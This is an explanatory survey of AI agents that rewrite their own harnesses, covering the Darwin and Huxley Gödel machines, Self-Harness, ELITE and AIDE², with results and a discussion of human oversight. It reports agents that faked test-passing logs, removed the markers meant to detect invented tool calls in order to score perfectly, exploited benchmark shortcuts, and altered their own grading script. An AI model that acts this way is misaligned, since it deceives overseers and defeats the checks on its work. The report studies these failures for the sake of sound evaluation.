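# AI agents that modify their own tools: small-scale recursive self-improvement and human oversight

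## What a self-improvement loop is, and what would close it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system creates a better AI system, which creates a better one in turn. The idea is about sixty years old, but it was speculative for most of that time because no program could do a useful share of the work of building its successor. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that this has changed because current models can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and stay on a task for long stretches, and that AI companies have started to pursue the process on purpose.

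In the smaller-scale versions that exist so far, agents edit the software they run in or the code that trains other models, and people still perform some of the steps. Judging how far such a case is from the full process requires terms for the parts of an agent and for the way it changes.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that lets it act, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory and control logic. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent, is a harness around the model Claude.

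According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model acts through the harness, which assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions and everything that has happened so far. The model outputs text that either ends the job or requests a tool, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

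Those commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files, network and time. Codex's harness adds a description of these limits to the prompt, along with instructions on when to ask the user for permission. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and external tools that users add must enforce their own limits.

The last part is the training code, the programs that produce the weights, including the low-level routines that run on the chips. The programmer never sees this code, and a Claude Code session doesn't change the weights that Anthropic's training code produced. The harness does change a little in everyday use. Claude Code saves notes to a memory file as it works, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file load at the start of each later session.

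### The same thing in symbols

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the harness. The conversation so far and any half-finished plans are not part of the pair, since they vanish when the task ends. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, give a compact formula for one round of improvement:

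$$A_{t+1} = \text{IMPROVE}(A_{0:t};\, S_t)$$

The new agent depends on $A_{0:t}$, the history of all versions so far, and on $S_t$, the feedback (test results, transcripts, critiques and proposed edits). The history matters because a loop can branch from an old version instead of always building on the latest one.

A loop can hold the harness fixed and change the weights $\theta$, for instance by training the model on data it generated itself. This is slow and expensive, and it alters the model's behavior everywhere. Or it can hold the weights fixed and change only $\Sigma$, which is faster and easier to undo. Any gains then come from making better use of the same model.

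### Six steps, and who performs them

The formula does not specify who carries out IMPROVE. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide a round into generating a candidate, getting feedback on it and deciding what to retain. A finer division makes the human part easier to see. In the failing-tests job it comes out like this:

| Step | What it settles | Who performs it |
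|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | What would count as better | The programmer |
| Propose | Which change to try | The model |
| Implement | The actual edit | The model, through the harness's tools |
| Evaluate | Whether the change works | The project's test suite |
| Accept | Whether to keep it | The programmer, if the harness is set to ask before each edit; otherwise nobody, until someone looks at the result |
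| Deploy | Whether it goes into use | The programmer, who asks for the commit |

Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. This safety check does not establish that an edit is good.

So far the agent is repairing the programmer's code, which isn't self-improvement. If the programmer points the same agent at the source code of the agent's own harness, the six steps become a self-improvement loop, with no new technology. In the strict sense, the loop is closed only when no step needs a human, including choosing the goal and accepting changes.

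### Inheritance and recursion

An ordinary training run makes a huge number of small changes to a model, each building on the last, but people don't call this recursive self-improvement because the procedure that computes the changes stays the same throughout. Two conditions distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary training.

In a self-improvement loop, later behavior must start from the change the system made. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets this condition for robots. An agent that corrects its own answer within one conversation doesn't meet it. The changed system must also make the next change. Zhou and colleagues include both conditions in their definition, which requires the system to retain its modifications and then use the updated version to produce more.

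These conditions are easier to meet than they sound. On a generous reading, Claude Code's memory file meets both, since an agent that has loaded its old notes writes the new ones, and Zhou and colleagues include memory methods in their survey. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing distinction by giving a separate name, the improver, to the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. An agent can get better at its tasks over many rounds while its improver stays the same, so rising task scores are not evidence that the improver has improved.

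*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics, turns this into a scale of evidence with four levels, from lowest to highest: adaptation within a single task, a lasting gain in capability, a revision of the improvement process that later rounds inherit, and a verified gain in the improver itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a test for the top level. Gains compound if the successor can achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a larger one with the same resources. This is hard to test because easy improvements tend to go first, so a better improver working on harder problems may appear no better than its predecessor.

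### Good's argument and the Gödel machine

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations often drop that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes.

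The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. It assumes a machine that is already better than people at everything, which leaves them nothing to do in the loop. Current agents are better than people at some steps and worse at others, and the argument does not show what happens when a person still picks the goal or approves the change.

Early programs had this problem. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned bad rules by hand. In the table's terms, a person did the evaluating and accepting.

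*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that would use proof to take the person out of those two steps. The machine starts with a program containing an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the program paired with a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting would yield less. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. Schmidhuber shows that such a rewrite is globally optimal relative to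 the axioms and resources.

A Gödel machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements cannot be proved even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. People still have to write the first axioms and the first utility function. Modern systems have dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, relies on benchmark tests instead.

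### What improves, and who validates it

When tests replace proofs, a self-improvement loop depends on its evaluator, the part that decides whether a change is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them along two axes.

One way to classify the papers is by what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behavior during use, including its own harness and memory. In 340, it improves the weights by training on self-generated data or rewards. Another 318 papers focus on the evaluator, 139 use AI to do AI research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

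The other axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal validates changes while people audit outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the work falls in the human-on-the-loop category. Chen and colleagues' "closed" is also weaker than the strict sense, because their axes deliberately take the objective as given, so a loop can count as closed even if a person chose its goal.

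The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that stronger evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse, and almost every newer system in the survey ties its self-criticism to some external signal. Closing the loop would also require automating the choice of research direction, which Chen and colleagues identify as the bottleneck that keeps humans involved. Better verification would solve part of that problem, but the system would still have to decide what deserves evaluation, which the ranking doesn't address.

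The paper counts deserve some caution. Keyword rules and a single annotator sorted the papers, and roughly one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary search is off-topic. The counts also miss work that AI companies have not published, which may well include the most advanced loops. A later survey of the same name by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but it finds no reliably accelerating self-improvement yet.

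### The dispute over the word "self"

If people supply the goals, computing power and tests, it is fair to ask what is improving itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that something has to generate the signal that guides improvement, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. A system with no outside source of direction resembles a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. As evidence, Salvaggio cites a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, argues more bluntly that AI assists the process, while people still select and check its objectives and data from outside.

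Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects on different grounds. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the term in 2008, it meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. Today's models have no special insight into their own weights, so an AI doing AI research works on a black box, much as a human researcher does. Lermen still expects such research to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback and with successors that may drift from the original goals.

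Defenders of the term can reply that Good wrote of machines designing better machines, which does not require one program to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the recursion may run through a combination of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. Defenders can add that dependence on outside resources proves little, since human researchers also rely on electricity they do not generate.

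The reply works for computing power. It works less well for goals and tests, because whoever sets those decides what the loop improves. The microphone comparison, for its part, fits a system that grades itself far better than one that answers to a test suite it did not write. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* in fact concedes much of the point, requiring that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement specify how much human involvement remains, and where. That can be done case by case, whichever word one prefers:

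- What does the loop change: the harness, the weights, the training code, or the evaluator?
- Who performs each of the six steps?
- What is the evaluator, and can the agent alter it or score well without doing the intended work?
- Do later rounds inherit the change, and does the changed system make the next one?
- Do the gains hold up on tests the loop never saw, and does each round make the next one cheaper or larger?

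## Coding agents that rewrite their own harness

In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI released the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. The agent can rewrite the Python code around the model, but the model's weights stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow a full round of self-modification.

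### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent is deliberately crude, with a short prompt, a tool for shell commands and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite a whole file. It is the first entry in an archive, and each iteration produces one new candidate for the archive.

A round begins with the choice of a parent. Every agent in the archive gets a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

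Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks that agent $i$ solved, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The first factor favors high scorers, and the second favors agents with few children. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks but has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. A childless agent that solves 40% gets 0.27, so the machine is more likely to pick the lower-scoring one. A childless agent that solves only 20% still gets 0.05.

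Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch it submitted and the hidden tests that the patch did not pass. It then proposes one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket programmers file to request a fix. The parent receives the issue as an ordinary coding job and edits a copy of its own code to resolve it. The edited copy is the child.

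The child is then tested on a benchmark. One set of runs used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent gets a real software project and bug report and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Another used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. To save money, testing on SWE-bench goes in stages. The child first gets 10 tasks, to see whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more, and it gets a further 140 only if it solves over 40% and ranks among the two best agents so far.

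Any child that runs and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The score affects only its chance of becoming a parent later. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children qualified for the archive.

People chose the goal, o1 proposed the changes, and the agent implemented them. The changes were then tested on a benchmark and accepted by a fixed rule. Nobody deployed the results. The agent could not edit the rule for choosing parents or the code that maintains the archive, so a good part of the improver never changed.

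### Scores, controls and cost

The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 iterations the best one solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A late-2026 model in much the same starting harness solves more than 50% of the tasks before any self-improvement.

The edits are ones a competent programmer would make in the first week. The machine extended the editing tool so that it could show a range of lines and replace a single string. It also changed the workflow so that the agent makes several attempts at a task, takes earlier attempts into account in later ones, and has a model choose among them.

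Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the machine with parts removed. The Polyglot column here shows results on a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

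The version in which the first agent makes every edit is the most direct test of recursion. Its coding agents still evolve, but the agent editing them never improves, and progress tapers off early. The gap of about ten points between this version and the full machine is evidence that improved agents were better at making the next change. Improved agents also broke themselves less often, as only 32.5% of the children in this version could still edit code. The comparison is imperfect because the full machine cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run and this version about $10,000. But luck is unlikely to explain this version's score of 28.0% on Polyglot, where three runs of the full machine averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

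Without an archive of earlier agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved, because one bad edit handicaps every later one. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that scored below their own parents, and the machine would not have followed that path if it had always branched from the best agent. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues had published a month earlier, does roughly that. SICA is also a single agent that solves coding problems and edits its own codebase, but it builds on the best version found so far.

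A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 child agents reached this test, so evaluation accounted for at least $14,000 of the total.

It is less clear whether the gains are general. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, which it had never seen, and it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. When they replaced the original model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the first harness 19.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed smaller gains. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, and with either of two Claude models in place of the original, it raised the Polyglot score by little more than a point. Zhang and colleagues interpret all of these results as general improvement, which seems too generous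 for the Polyglot agent.

### An agent that disabled its own check

Sakana AI's web article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the machine had to reduce a form of cheating. Some agents had skipped their unit tests and written logs falsely showing that the tests had run and passed. These logs then became part of the agents' context, and the agents carried on as if their code worked.

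The researchers made invented tool calls a target for self-improvement. They added special markers to tool use, wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect invented calls, and had the machine optimize the score. Many of the resulting agents did address the problem, but some removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. The function could then no longer detect invented calls, and one of these agents got a perfect score.

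The score could not have revealed this, because the agent had scored perfectly. People noticed because they read the code changes, which the archive records along with every version of the agent. Sakana AI calls the case easily detected, and deleting a marker is indeed a very visible form of sabotage. But detecting it still depended on someone reading the changes, and the experiment was small enough for people to do that.

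A common remedy is to put the evaluator out of the agent's reach. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a framework for comparing such systems, recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox. This protects a test suite well, but it is harder to apply to a check like this one, which depends on traces that the agent's own code must produce.

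### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin machine favors parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it weak. Their alternative borrows the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, in its simplest form, as

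$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\,a)}U(a')\Big]$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree of agents, $\pi$ is the search procedure, and $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree at the end of the search. $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade, or family, of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. The measure is therefore the expected score of the best agent in $a$'s clade when the budget runs out. Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with the exact value of this measure could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions to accept or reject a change. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use none of the budget and that only the final agent matters.

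Nobody has exact knowledge of the future, so the Huxley machine estimates the quantity from the past. It pools the test results of an agent and all its existing descendants and computes the share of passes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{passes in the clade}}{\text{passes in the clade}+\text{failures in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 of 10 each. A has the better score, but its clade (A and its children together) passes 11 of 30, while B's passes 16 of 30, so the Huxley machine would favor building on B.

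The estimate is an average, while the definition is based on the best member. The machine narrows that gap by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. It also separates creating a child agent from testing it. At each step it either creates a new agent or runs an existing one on a single task, so an agent that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a full round of testing. In both cases it draws a random plausible success rate for each candidate, based on the record so far, and picks the candidate with the highest draw. This gives agents with few tests some chance of being chosen.

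Wang and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing it with how well each agent's descendants actually performed, excluding results that would have revealed the answer. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with each estimate weighted by the number of tests behind it, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin machine's criterion and 0.44 for SICA's. Without weighting, the lead on the same tasks was much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.41 and 0.44.

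The Huxley machine's agents were only slightly better than the others. From a start of 40%, it reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks, the Darwin machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, a difference of two tasks at each step. SICA also broke down partway through its run because its queries were too long for the model. The Huxley machine more clearly used less computing, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin machine. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading harness built by people, with the same model.

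In the 60-task SWE-bench comparison, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the test tasks, both using the same harness. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5's knowledge of how to build a good agent.

### Small edits from recurring failures

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses one model for both jobs and draws on a survey of failures instead of a single failed task. The agent first works through a set of tasks with its current harness. The system then labels each failure with what the test finally rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and which general habit was involved, and groups failures whose labels match. Two runs may both time out, for instance, but if one agent was stuck repeating a command and the other was still exploring files, they need different repairs.

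The model uses the groups to propose several small edits, each aimed at one habit. The system tests every edited harness on two sets of tasks, one that supplied the failures and one that the model never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. If it accepts several edits, it merges them, and the next round starts from the merged harness.

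The experiments used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. On the unseen set, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for the model MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% for Qwen3.5, and from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5.

The three models ended up with different harnesses. MiniMax tended to explore until time ran out, so its new instructions have it create the required output file early, and a limit on tool messages redirects it when it goes on too long. Qwen3.5 often had trouble with the file editor. In one run it wrote the script the task required, failed repeatedly to edit it, deleted it and stopped. After a tool error, its new harness reminds it which file must exist at the end. GLM-5 lost its environment settings between commands and now has instructions to make them persist.

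These repairs look sensible, but the percentages probably overstate their benefit. Zhang and colleagues call the unseen set "held-out", yet its results partly determine which edits are kept, so it isn't a held-out test in the strict sense. The set is also small. The percentages fit 21 tasks with two attempts each, which would mean MiniMax rose from 17 passes to 26 out of 42. On the larger set, which supplied the failures, MiniMax gained only seven points. One would normally expect a larger gain there than on the unseen set, but selection among noisy results could produce this pattern.

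### Merging edits without scoring them

Most of the work in all these systems is running candidates through tasks. The amount of work checking takes also matters for AIDE², a research agent that improves its own program. ELITE, a method that Ren and colleagues call evaluation-free, removes the checking step from the loop.

In each generation, the model lists seven limitations of its current harness, the parent, and writes a separate new version of the parent to fix each one. Simple scripts discard any version that doesn't compile, import or keep the required interfaces. The model then compares the surviving versions, judges which changes complement each other, overlap or conflict, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. In one case, one version could read a command's complete output and another reported the command's exit status, and the merged agent did both. The new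 agent replaces the parent only if it passes a stricter set of checks. No step in the loop measures whether any version solves more tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared the three methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of longer software jobs. All three methods started from the same harness and used the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Task evaluations during the search | Hours | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
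|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin machine | 810 | 43.15 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley machine | 800 | 15.66 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.90 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro the methods are practically tied, with less than two tasks between first and last. But the Darwin and Huxley machines had used those same 60 tasks to guide their search, so their scores there don't show how well they do on new tasks. On the two benchmarks that no method had seen, these two machines gained almost nothing or got worse, while ELITE gained nine points on one and five on the other.

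Ren and colleagues also ran a variant of ELITE that tested the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of merging them. The Pro score rose to 91.7%, but the Polyglot score fell to 62.0%, below that of the starting agent. This was a single run, but the result agrees with the table.

A loop still needs checks. When Ren and colleagues removed the simple scripts, the final agent scored 59.4% on Pro and did worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks. In one generation they examined afterwards, six of the seven versions solved between 77% and 83% of the Pro tasks, and the seventh solved 3%. The model read the code well enough to build a decent agent from these versions, but the scripts can't detect whether an agent that runs has become worse, and two accepted updates in that same run lowered the score.

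The order of the gains bears on whether improvements compound. In the run that Ren and colleagues analyzed, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four added a total of five percentage points. This pattern would be expected if the loop fixed the obvious defects first and then had fewer left to fix, though the remaining tasks may also be harder.

### How much of the gain is a better harness

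A score can rise even if the harness is no better, because the loop has learned the quirks of the benchmark or because the new harness uses more computing per task, for example by trying five times and picking the best answer. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to separate these effects from real improvement. They disabled every benchmark-specific shortcut they could find in harnesses evolved by three methods, and measured how far the score fell. They also gave the original harness as much computing as the evolved one and measured how far its score rose. Real improvement can account for at most the part of the gain that neither test explains.

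In 21 cases with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average, and extra computing for another 14%. In one multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 practice questions had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three methods found this pattern and built it into the harness. For a very small model playing a text-based household game, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line program that won every practice game without calling the model.

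Results were better on software tasks. On SWE-bench, shortcuts and extra compute explained little of the gain in most cases, although two of the evolved harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's attempt to improve its own harness for SWE-bench produced no gain.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether retrying tasks would work better than harness evolution for the same effort. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models stronger than those in the Self-Harness experiments. With five attempts per task and access to the tests, the unchanged harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, and harness evolution solved 79.0%. They then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the selected harnesses on 34 tasks not used in either step. The average score on those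 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

This seems at odds with the large gains in *Self-Harness* on nearly the same benchmark. Two likely reasons are the missing clean test and the strength of the models. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which moderately capable models benefited most from an evolved harness. Very weak models failed to follow the new guidance, and the strongest ones needed it only for long and complex problems.

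Games with unfamiliar rules seem to be such a problem. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their harness while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games that come without instructions. With the same number of moves allowed, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 on a scale that measures efficiency against human players, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes, which raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score in one game from 11.8 to 100. Each harness suits only one game, so these results show a model adapting to a task. That is valuable, but it differs from a lasting improvement that carries over to the next task.

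### Is there a ceiling when the weights never change?

An agent that can improve its harness but not its underlying model seems to have a limit, since eventually the remaining failures will come from the model. Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin machine as inherently bounded in this way.

Shah and Kathrotia describe how to tell whether a failure comes from the harness or the model. If the model's reasoning contains the right fix but the editing tool rejects the patch, or if the agent solves the task on one try but not on another, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and the model has all the information it needs but still gets the logic wrong each time, changing the harness is unlikely to help.

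Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, tested how far a fixed model could improve its performance by rewriting its harness. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played text-based games, rewrote its harness between rounds, and also rewrote part of the rewriting procedure. It gained between 15 and 39 percentage points on games of moderate difficulty, but nothing on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Zhou attributes the lack of improvement on NetHack to the limits of the model and to feedback too sparse to learn from, but the experiment can't separate these two causes. Zhou had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play, so part of the gain on the easier games may come from the harness compensating for the missing reasoning.

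The limit on how much an agent can improve by revising its harness seems to depend on the model. In a different NetHack test, with richer feedback and 12 hours per run, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score from 44.3 to 61.3 by revising its harness, while GPT-5.4 did not improve. Changing the model can also matter more than evolving the harness. The Darwin machine's first agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang, Piękos and colleagues started from much the same agent at 40% with GPT-5 mini, and Ren and colleagues at 64% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison is rough because the task subsets differ, but changing the model did more here than 80 rounds of self-modification. Changing the model is not always enough, though, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the first harness and performed well only in the evolved one.

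The ceiling may not be a hard one, because a harness can contain any program, including programs that do things the model can't do by itself. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet people have gone from stone tools to computers by building on what earlier generations left behind. An agent with fixed weights could in principle accumulate tools in the same way. The household game is a very small example, in which a program plays perfectly for a model that can't. But a much stronger model wrote that program, for a game it probably already knew. A model improving its own harness would be limited by what it can invent and recognize as useful, and no experiment so far has run long enough to find that limit. The longest runs here lasted about two weeks, and ELITE got most of its gain from the first update it accepted.

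## A research agent that improves its own program

The coding agents in the previous section got better at fixing software, and their designers had to assume that this would also make them better at editing themselves. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, comes closer to testing that second skill. It improves a research agent, a program that edits code to raise its score on a given measure. The research agent is itself code that can be scored, so improving it is the same kind of task it already does, and if self-improvement compounds anywhere at this scale, it should do so here.

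### Two nested loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop in which the agent does research tasks and an outer loop that rewrites the agent.

In the inner loop, the agent receives a working codebase and a dollar budget that covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the code. It writes a new version, runs it, reads the score and repeats until the money runs out, then submits one version. The tasks cover machine learning, programming contest puzzles, and the harnesses of other agents.

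While it works, the agent sees only a public score. Its grade comes from private data that it never sees:

$$g(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{priv}}_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, $r^{\text{priv}}_t$ is the score on that task's private data, and $T$ is the number of tasks. Because the score uses private data, tuning a solution to quirks of the public data doesn't help. The budget is fixed, so an agent can't raise its score by spending more.

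In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The rewritten agent does all the tasks and replaces the previous best if its grade is higher.

In the main run, that other agent was the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next round, but the production agent did all the editing. In this respect, AIDE² is less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each parent edits its own code.

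### Eight days and seven accepted rewrites

The run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites of a deliberately simple first agent. Seven of them set a new best grade, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and together raised it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

Srikanth and colleagues describe the combined effect of the seven rewrites rather than each one separately, and they find it unclear which parts of the final agent matter. One large change is in how the agent searches. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from a single early draft. The final agent drafts solutions under five strategies, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and keeps developing several lines of solutions. It usually picks the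 next strategy by a standard rule that favors those with good results and those it has rarely tried. Every five steps it also continues the best solution under a different strategy, which helps when further polishing no longer improves it.

The other large change is in memory. The first agent put the full history of its attempts into its prompts, and some runs ended because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window. The final agent instead uses a short summary, and adds up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its attempts crash. On two benchmarks, this made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

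The final agent also has some safeguards of uneven value. One reminds the model that private data will decide the score. Another penalizes suspiciously lucky solutions, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it never changed a choice. A third is a patch the agent added on one task to stop the private scoring script from crashing on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed this flaw instead of exploiting it. But the patch also means that the code under test could change how its own grading ran, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the repaired script rather than a better agent.

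Some of the improvement may also be luck. The seven accepted gains average only 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

### Results outside the loop

The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench consists of optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of tasks in realistic research codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem the run did not include. Higher scores are better on all four.

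| Benchmark | First agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

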